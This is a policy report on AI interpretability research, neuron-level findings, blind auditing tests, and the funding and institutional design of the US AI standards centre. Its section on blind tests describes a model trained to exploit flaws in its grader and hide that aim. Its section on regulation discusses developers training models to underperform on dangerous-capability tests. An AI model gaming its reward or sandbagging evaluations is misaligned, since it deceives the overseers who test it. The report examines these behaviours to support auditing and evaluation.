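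The argument that interpretability would speed AI adoption is plausible but largely untested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses, and that it is a legal barrier where lenders have to explain their mortgage decisions. But a lender can already comply by using a simple scoring formula, so it loses only the extra accuracy a large model might bring. The Action Plan attributes slow adoption to distrust, lack of understanding, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, and interpretability would do little about the regulation.

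People adopt many things they can't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody showed how it worked until 1971. Doctors accept a new drug mainly because it did well in clinical trials, which are closer to evaluation than to interpretability. Google's users don't know how it ranks pages. Bau and colleagues are right that biochemistry helps companies invent drugs, but that supports interpretability more as a way to build better AI than as a condition for using it.

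Testing the claim about adoption would require offering similar institutions the same AI system with and without an interpretability tool and seeing which ones bought it. Nobody seems to have done this. DARPA's program page, *AI Forge*, rightly presents faster adoption as a hypothesis. Goodfire, an American company, lists one commercial example, an October 2025 project that put interpretability tools into production at Rakuten to detect personal information. Rakuten is Japanese, so the sale gave a foreign company the more trustworthy product.

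### What governments have paid for

DARPA funded similar work through its Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested explanations on their intended users. Its teams measured both user satisfaction and decision quality, which matters because an explanation can please users without improving their decisions. Users generally preferred systems that provided explanations. The explanations helped most on difficult tasks and when the AI was wrong, but complicated ones could slow people down. The program mostly predated today's large language models, so its techniques are more dated than its testing methods.

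The National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in 2024. To study a model's internals, a researcher normally needs its weights, but a company that hands over the weights gives away its product. NDIF is designed so that the researcher instead sends a program to the computers that hold the model. The program reads or changes the model's internal calculations, and the researcher gets back only the results. The operator can monitor the work and limit how much anyone downloads. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a researcher limited to one gigabyte a day would need at least 140 days to copy it. This protects the weights well enough for many purposes, but a grant to NDIF can't make companies agree to put their models there.

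In June 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI launched AI Forge, the program that the Action Plan had proposed. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, the program will fund projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, and expects to choose several a year. Five projects at $3 million each would total $15 million, spread across interpretability and two other fields. The request drew nearly 130 responses, with each university allowed only one. DARPA planned to open the forum in summer 2026 to choose and manage the projects, but its program page still describes the forum as upcoming.

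Britain's AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public and private funders. The project supports research on keeping AI systems under human control, and interpretability is one of several fields it covers.

Private funding for interpretability is much larger. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, so one startup has received over twenty times NSF's grant to NDIF. The large AI companies don't publish what they spend on their own interpretability teams. For AI as a whole, CSIS puts federal research spending outside defense at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. A national commission had recommended $16 billion of federal spending for 2025. CSIS argues that public research encourages private research instead of replacing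 it, because companies build on the early results.

In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told Congress that companies naturally spend less on understanding their models than on finding uses for them, and suggested an interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion. Unlike the geneticists, who had a fixed number of letters to read, interpretability researchers have no defined point at which their work would be complete.

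Goodfire's fundraising weakens the claim that the market won't pay for interpretability at all, but investors still have little reason to pay for a facility where competitors can study one another's models, or for free tools that everyone uses. They have even less reason to pay for a blind test that might show their own company's method doesn't work. DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that national security uses lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is true of some military problems, but banks and hospitals also want to know why an AI system failed and can pay to find out.

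### Reading a neuron

Goodfire's recent work shows what researchers actually read off a model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a language model processes each token, it represents the token and its context as a long list of numbers, x. Each neuron combines those numbers in two ways and multiplies the results:

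a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here g and u are lists of weights learned in training. The first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the gate is open and the neuron's activation a is about 5.7. If g · x is −5 instead, the gate is nearly shut and a is only about −0.07. The neuron then multiplies a by another fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the model's running calculation. A negative a reverses the sign of this contribution, so researchers often study the neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately.

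A researcher can study a neuron by looking for what the passages that make it fire strongly have in common, but this can mislead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama that fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's role becomes obvious once the researcher looks at what it contributes to the output. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper.

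Tigges and colleagues tested whether such readings are accurate. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each text, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depended mostly on a small number of strong activations. They then traced which parts of the model drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and had AI agents write a short description of its role. Another AI model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

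That last test is hard to pass by luck, but a predictor with 95% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the predictor is wrong 5% of the time on passages of either kind. In a thousand passages, it would raise about 50 false alarms and catch the one real case, so about 98% of its alarms would be wrong. An inspector looking for a rare, dangerous behavior needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a researcher checking whether a description makes sense.

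### How clean are the neurons?

In 2023 most researchers had little hope of interpreting individual neurons. In an automated study, OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to split the original model's overlapping concepts into individual features.

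In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had started the OpenAI study, estimates that in one Alibaba model about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have often started with one idea and extended to others connected to it. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

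These results are encouraging, but the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a measured improvement, because the models differ, the tools are better, and the researchers changed what they counted as understanding a neuron. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata took the figure out of a draft, but early readers felt lost without a number. A metrologist would not accept a quantity with so little agreement about its definition, although the figure may still point research in a useful direction.

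The remaining 2–4% also matter. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group's study of 23 open models, soon challenged the claim that a model needs only a few neurons for each token. The group kept Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have far more neurons. The group also found that Goodfire had left one always-active part of its model out of the count. With that part included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons instead of about 8%.

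Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, whom the Federation's memo cites as skeptics, argued in 2025 that systems this complex may have no explanation short enough for people to use. Goodfire replies that AI agents can do the reading. Its agents did write useful descriptions, but someone then has to check their work. DARPA's research agenda states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and warns that automating them could produce fluent explanations that are wrong.

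### Is it a measurement yet?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. Standard software found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it had tested so many spots that some passed by chance. If a researcher tests 50,000 neurons for a link with deception, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass even if none is linked to deception.

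Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat each explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations, advice that metrologists would recognize. Tigges and colleagues partly met this standard by comparing neurons with random directions in the model.

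Part of interpretability is already close to metrology. Two laboratories that run the same text through the same weights will get the same activation for a given neuron, apart from tiny rounding differences, which is better agreement than most physical laboratories achieve. But activations have no natural unit. Doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its activation, and halving its output weights then leaves the model's behavior unchanged. An activation of 5.7 in one model therefore can't be compared with 5.7 in another. Switching the neuron off changes the model's predictions by an amount that is easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on that arbitrary scale.

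Looking inside a model gives researchers more evidence, but correctly labeling what they find is the greater difficulty. Others can check a claim that a neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", but a claim that it detects deception raises the same question of construct validity as a reasoning benchmark. It is also harder to settle, because nobody agrees what deception would look like inside a model.

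*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous critique of Goodfire's work, proposes a more demanding standard. An explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would, even on unfamiliar inputs such as gibberish or jailbreaks. A safety inspector most needs help with those inputs. Testingthewaters also points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' closed models.

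### Blind tests

The best way to test whether interpretability works is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but the training data were a large part of that access, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

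Shone and Dunlap found that when an auditor compares a model before and after its final training, neurons can help the auditor discover hidden behaviors. The comparison requires both versions, which a company would have, but a government testing a finished product might have only one.

The more elaborate methods have done less well on benchmarks. MIB, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether a method can find the parts of a model responsible for a known calculation. On one of its two main tasks, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. That result fits Cammarata's argument, and it also means that the field spent years on sparse autoencoders without knowing whether they worked better than neurons.

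Philanthropy funds some of the missing tests. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which some teams build deceptive models and others try to expose them without knowing what to look for. A government could run a similar contest every year, as NIST did with TREC, and publish both the failures and the successes. The contest would cost little compared with the research it would help evaluate.

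These tests should come before the memo's third recommendation, that federal purchasing favor interpretable systems. Agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. If they tried anyway, vendors would have a reason to supply persuasive explanations, and Méloux and colleagues have shown that these are easy to produce even for a network that has learned nothing.

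### Who would keep the lead?

Even if interpretability works and leads institutions to adopt more AI, the United States gains an advantage only if other countries can't easily do the same. Goodfire, an American startup, published its neuron research openly and did much of it on Chinese models, so Alibaba can read the findings about its own product for free.

Bau and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2025, when they complained that researchers studying reasoning models were using DeepSeek's R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its models' internals. OpenAI released an open-weight reasoning model that August, and researchers now study American open models too. But a company whose co-founder signed that complaint chose Chinese models, which suggests that access still shapes what researchers study. Wider access to American models would help, but it would also let foreigners learn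 from the results.

DARPA expects to limit the key researchers on AI Forge to US citizens and permanent residents, yet it prefers that they release their results under open-source licenses. These policies can work together because, although a published method spreads quickly, the skill of using it spreads with the people who have it. A country that trains more of these people may stay a year or two ahead, which could be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI. The lead would not last, however, and the restriction also excludes foreign researchers who might have done the best work.

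If the government kept the best interpretability methods secret, the military might gain an advantage, but banks and hospitals couldn't use the methods and outside scientists couldn't find mistakes in them. It also isn't clear that the United States should want to keep the methods from China, since Americans would be safer if Chinese developers could find a hidden flaw in a model before releasing it.

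For now, interpretability looks much more like basic science than a calibration service. A calibration laboratory needs an agreed quantity and a reference, and in late 2026 researchers were still arguing about whether to study neurons or something else. This is a reason to fund several rival approaches, give researchers shared access to large models, and expect some of the money to produce nothing, rather than write the current methods into a standard.

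NIST could still do something similar to its older work by building and documenting a set of models deliberately trained to misbehave in known ways. Shone and Dunlap tested their methods on models of this kind, which other researchers had trained. NIST could keep some of the hidden flaws secret and let anyone try to find them. Laboratories could then check their interpretability methods against flaws NIST already knows, somewhat as drug makers check their instruments against NIST's reference antibody.

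## The US center for AI standards: mandate, money and proposed designs

If NIST built a public collection of deliberately flawed models, CAISI would probably do the work. In late 2026, the center had a budget of roughly $10 million and no statute of its own, and it was on its third name in three years.

### Three names

The Biden administration founded the center within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the center's first budget was $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and that NIST's total budget fell by more than 10% that year. NIST brought together nearly 300 organizations to work on AI guidelines, and leading AI companies agreed to let it test their models.

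In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. In June it instead became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its focus shifted toward national security and foreign AI.

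The Department of Commerce also gave CAISI a diplomatic duty, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty fits badly with measurement work. Foreigners trust a metrology institute's results partly because the institute has nothing to gain from them. A European regulator who reads in a CAISI report that an American model is safe will know that CAISI's job includes arguing against European regulation.

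President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI then took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center's core work has changed less than its name. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, concentrating on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also compares American and foreign systems and looks for back doors in the foreign ones. NIST is not a regulator, so the center can't demand a model, fine a company or keep a product off the market.

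The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to this list. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The center's share includes recruiting leading researchers, testing for weapons risks, and tracking how quickly other countries adopt AI. The center would also help set up a clearinghouse where banks and utilities report attacks that used AI, so that others can defend themselves.

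### A small budget, partly borrowed

For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI work and allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million of it on the center, the same amount as in 2024. President Trump signed the funding act on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and so puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. That estimate is generous, because the loan predates the Action Plan, was meant for a narrower purpose, and adds nothing to the 2027 budget.

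NIST had 93 positions for all of its AI work in 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the center has only some of them. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including benefits and overhead, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if the center bought no computing.

The administration's 2027 request would raise the center's funding to $27 million according to IFP, or $28 million according to NIST's budget office. The budget submission adds $16.1 million and 34 positions for AI, plus $0.9 million for inflation, and IFP seems to have left out the inflation adjustment. The center would get the whole increase, and funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million.

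The same request would cut fundamental and applied metrology by $52.9 million, about three times what the center would gain. It would also cut quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology, the field that produced NIST's reference antibody, by $20.4 million. The administration evidently values AI testing as competitive infrastructure, but it doesn't apply that reasoning to NIST's older work on physical standards.

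### No 2027 appropriation yet

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by December 5, 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, not counting projects requested by individual members. The committee's Democrats say this is $119 million less than in 2026. The $725 million is also slightly less than the administration requested, so a full increase for the center would have to come from money for other laboratory work.

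The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive. Until the two chambers agree, agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending rate, so the center entered the fiscal year without the money for 34 new employees. It can't safely offer anyone a job that depends on a bill Congress might not pass.

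### How IFP gets to $84 million

IFP estimated the cost of the Action Plan's tasks by interviewing people at AI evaluation organizations and comparing the center's staffing with that of similar institutes. It describes two versions of the center. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models but would have no capacity for hackathons or joint work with DARPA. An "equipped" version, at $84 million, could do everything the plan assigns to the center.

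| Part of the estimate | What it covers | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recruiting researchers, hackathons, work with DARPA | 3.5 |
| Evaluations and standards | Designing tests for weapons risks, back doors and attacks | 24.6 |
| Monitoring | Running the tests, tracking foreign AI | 13.7 |
| Outreach | Sharing findings, international standards, industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support | Managers, operations, briefings | about 12.7 |
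| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff and overhead | about 7.1 |
| Computing | 8% of staff and overhead | about 5.7 |
| Total | | 84 |

IFP states the first four amounts, the percentages and the total. The other amounts are calculated from those. If staff costs are P, adding 10% for overhead gives 1.1P, and adding 18% of that for contracts and computing gives about 1.3P. A total of $84 million therefore implies staff costs of about $65 million, or 185 people at $350,000 each. That is twice the number of positions in all of NIST's AI work. The limited version would have about 57 people.

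Salaries affect IFP's total the most. IFP starts from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. Raising the average salary by $10,000 would add about $4.3 million to the total, while doubling the computing budget would add $5.7 million. IFP acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. FAS reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. If the center had to pay close to those rates, $84 million would cover a much smaller staff.

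The number of support staff is less clear. IFP plans for one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but the $12.7 million left for support staff would fund about one for every four. At the stated ratio, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. IFP's summary says the center needs "at least" $84 million, while its appendix says "up to" $84 million. The lower total fits the appendix better.

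Another assumption probably makes the estimate too low: IFP expects evaluations, once built, to run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the people who wrote them to run them. CAISI's hacking tests for DeepSeek V4 in 2026 already differed from those it used on earlier DeepSeek models in 2025. Tests become too easy as models improve, and public questions leak into training data. The $24.6 million for developing tests, the largest item, therefore looks more like an ongoing cost than a startup cost.

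IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to the work as Britain devotes to its institute. This comparison is less useful than the salary calculation, because testing a model costs no more for a large country than for a small one. The center's budget should depend on how many models it tests, how thoroughly it tests them, and how much of that work Britain or the companies have already done.

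### Four designs

The center's supporters disagree about what kind of institution should do the testing. Their proposals differ in who could pressure the institution over its results and in how it would recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies.

| Design | Proposed scale | Who could influence results | How it would hire experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center in statute | $20 million a year | Commerce Secretary, Congress, companies that grant access | Federal jobs, with higher pay for up to 15 people |
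| NIST Foundation | Depends on donations | Donors and the foundation's board | Privately funded fellowships |
| Federally funded research center | Tens of millions to $130 million a year | The sponsoring agency and the contractor | Outside the civil service |
| Tests bought by other agencies | Depends on orders | The agency that pays | Existing staff and people on loan |

#### A center in statute

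Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make the center harder to abolish or redirect. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the bill's text as of June 22, would name the new body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be the fourth name, and it has the same initials as the second.

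The bill expires five years after enactment, so it would not make the center permanent. It authorizes $20 million a year, which is less than IFP's limited version would cost, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reports that Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient for the center's duties before withdrawing an amendment for $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want the argument to delay the bill.

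The center could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit too, then withdrew the proposal because nobody knew the right number. Fifteen well-paid people could lead a small center, but they would be less than a tenth of the staff in IFP's equipped version.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no fixed term. Publications would go through NIST's normal internal review, which offers some protection against findings being rewritten. But the director could still withhold an evaluation, because the bill says the director "may" publish one and doesn't require it. This matters because of reports that the government had told the center to stop publishing, which prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

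The bill would also give companies influence. The center would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Developers will share more on those terms. But the center can download a Chinese open-weight model and report everything it finds, while its knowledge of an unreleased American model comes largely from the developer. The bill would therefore write into law an imbalance already visible in CAISI's reports.

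#### A foundation with private money

The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to raise money from companies and philanthropies. Congress has set up seven such foundations for other research agencies since the 1980s. IFP, which supports the idea, reports that these foundations raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar spent on their administration. That figure measures fundraising rather than results, and the best-known donations went to causes with much wider appeal than NIST's work. The CDC Foundation, for example, raised nearly $600 million early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

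A foundation could pay AI researchers closer to market rates and place them at NIST as fellows for a few years. It could also pay for small companies to help write international documentary standards. One expert estimates that this costs a firm about $300,000 a year for one engineer. NIST can't easily provide this support itself without losing its neutrality, because it would be favoring small firms over large ones.

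The obvious donors are the companies whose models the center tests. There is a respectable precedent for such gifts, since Werner Siemens gave the German institute its land while running a company that needed electrical standards. But Siemens wanted an accurate ohm, which served his competitors equally well, whereas an AI company that pays a fellow's salary may want a particular answer about its own model. IFP warns Congress to guard against conflicts of interest and says the foundation shouldn't replace public funding. A sensible rule would let private money support test methods and training but not evaluations of named models.

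#### A contractor-run laboratory

FAS proposes creating a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center. The government pays for such a center, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it under contract. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, is one example. NASA decides to send a rover to Mars, for example, and the laboratory works out how to build it.

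This design offers the strongest formal protection for independence. Federal rules require such a center to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and work in the public interest. Its agreement with its sponsor can last up to five years at a time, which would spare its staff some of the uncertainty of annual budgets. The Commerce Department would still choose the contractor, approve projects and decide whether to renew. FAS concedes that the Energy Department's closer supervision of its own laboratories has brought complaints of micromanagement.

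FAS argues that the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as the AI companies, because it would be outside the federal pay scale and let researchers publish. Its cost comparison doesn't support this very well. Its model for the full-size laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is $186,000 per employee for everything, including buildings and computers, or about half of what IFP allows for one government scientist. A laboratory that competed with AI companies on pay would need either far fewer people or far more money. A smaller prototype, with dozens of researchers, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

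The proposed laboratory would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department needed 17 months to establish its existing cybersecurity center, from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. And the government must have enough expertise of its own to judge the contractor's work. FAS assigns that role to CAISI, so the laboratory would strengthen the case for a competent center within NIST rather than remove the need for one.

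#### Tests for other agencies

Federal agencies can already buy services from one another under the Economy Act. The Department of Energy, for example, could pay CAISI to test a model it wanted to use. Other agencies, universities and nonprofits can also lend staff to CAISI. IFP considers these stopgaps too small for even a limited center.

An agency that pays for a test decides what to measure and may keep the results private. This doesn't have to ruin the work, since defense and intelligence agencies paid for much of TREC and NIST still published its results. But TREC was a program that NIST designed and several agencies supported. A center funded only by orders for individual tests would have nobody to pay for research into whether its tests are valid, because that is the hardest work in the field to sell to a customer.

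IFP also suggests moving money within NIST, whose leaders control much of its laboratory budget. Raising the center's budget from $11 million to $84 million would take about 9% of NIST's laboratory funding, excluding members' projects. NIST could do this without waiting for Congress, but the money would come from laboratories that the 2027 request already proposes to cut.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

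All four designs let companies refuse a test. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would take away that choice, though none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

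Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

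The best reason to combine testing with enforcement is to secure access to models, since a company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers and show the government a less dangerous one. Voluntary agreements work while companies benefit from them, and they are most likely to fail for the models the government most needs to test. A legal right to inspect would address this problem. A regulator also needs staff who understand the tests, or it will depend on the companies to explain them, much as NIST depended on the NSA's mathematics when it approved a flawed encryption standard.

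Under H.R. 9363, if the center found that a model helps people make chemical weapons, the information the company had supplied could not be used to regulate that activity. The center could warn the company and brief the White House, but the company would not break any rule by ignoring the warning.

Enforcement also affects the measurement by changing companies' incentives, which is the main argument for keeping the two separate. The Chinese company Z.ai wanted its model to score high on mathematics in CAISI's tests, and its prompt raised those scores. A company that would lose the right to sell its model if the model did too well on a hacking test would want a low score. It could withhold useful advice from the testers, or train the model to do badly on anything that looks like the test. A regulator can punish this if it can prove it, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the model is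 weak or the company has hidden its strength.

A legal limit also means that small measurement errors can have large consequences. Suppose a law blocks any model that solves more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the test has a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points. A model that would solve 47% of all such tasks would still score above the limit about 16% of the time, and the government would ban it by mistake. It would wrongly allow a model that would solve 53% equally often. Regulators of drugs and aircraft accept errors like these, but they have better evidence that their tests measure the right thing than anyone yet has for AI tests.

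Measurement can become political even when it is kept separate from enforcement. The National Bureau of Standards had no regulatory power in 1953, when its director nearly lost his job over its battery tests. Once anyone relies on a measurement to restrict a product, the manufacturer has a reason to attack whoever took the measurement.

The regulation of shop scales could be a workable model for separating measurement from enforcement. NIST maintains the reference weights, while state and local inspectors, who answer to different governments, decide whether a shopkeeper may use a scale. For AI, a regulator could have the power to demand access to a model and block its release, while a separate center developed and ran the tests and published how uncertain the results were. Companies would no longer be able to refuse access, and the center's staff would not have to defend the regulator's decisions.

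The three proposals would make that separation difficult by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, where NIST already is. The Secretary of Commerce would oversee both the tests and the rulings based on them, while being responsible for promoting American exports. If Congress wants to keep the regulator there, it could add two provisions that H.R. 9363 lacks: a fixed term for the center's director and a requirement to publish results by a set date, with only dangerous details redacted.

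## The move of US model testing into a classified process in 2026

While Congress argued over CAISI's budget and legal status, the White House gave the most sensitive part of AI testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the NSA uses classified tests to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. In early November, the rules of the new process were still secret, and CAISI had no permanent director.

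### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this kind of change securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which they look for the answers to four questions:

1. Who declares a threat?
2. Whom do they have to persuade?
3. What do they say needs protecting?
4. Which exceptional measures follow?

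Declaring a threat securitizes an issue only if the audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking normal rules, such as those on open debate or publication. Whether the threat is real is a separate question, since governments handle many real dangers by ordinary means. Car crashes, for example, kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the government still publishes its crash-test results.

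Buzan and colleagues accept that securitization is sometimes unavoidable, but they generally regard it as a failure of ordinary politics because it shuts out people who might object. Didier Bigo, a political scientist in Paris, criticized their theory for putting too much weight on speeches. In his view, security professionals often bring an issue into their field through routine decisions about budgets, databases and jurisdiction, without having to persuade the public.

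### Claude Mythos and the alarm of spring 2026

Anthropic was the first to raise the alarm about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, announcing in April 2026 that it could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. When it proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. The White House had already banned Anthropic's models from military use in March, after the company tried to limit their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

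The government first responded through CAISI. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and NIST said developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

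Most of this work was already private before June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The events of June made a shift to open testing of American models harder.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House first drafted an order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement. The order he signed on June 2 shortened the period to 30 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process that would work roughly as follows:

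1. A developer asks the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies test the model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides whether it is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

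The order doesn't publicly define a covered frontier model. The agencies designing the process had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. But the order doesn't name NIST among the bodies the NSA's director is to consult when deciding on a model.

The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In a law firm's guide for clients, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) caution that a company that does not take part may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

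Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two models without using the order, by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within 90 minutes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as, in effect, a licensing regime. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its results had little influence on a decision driven by competing presidential advisers.

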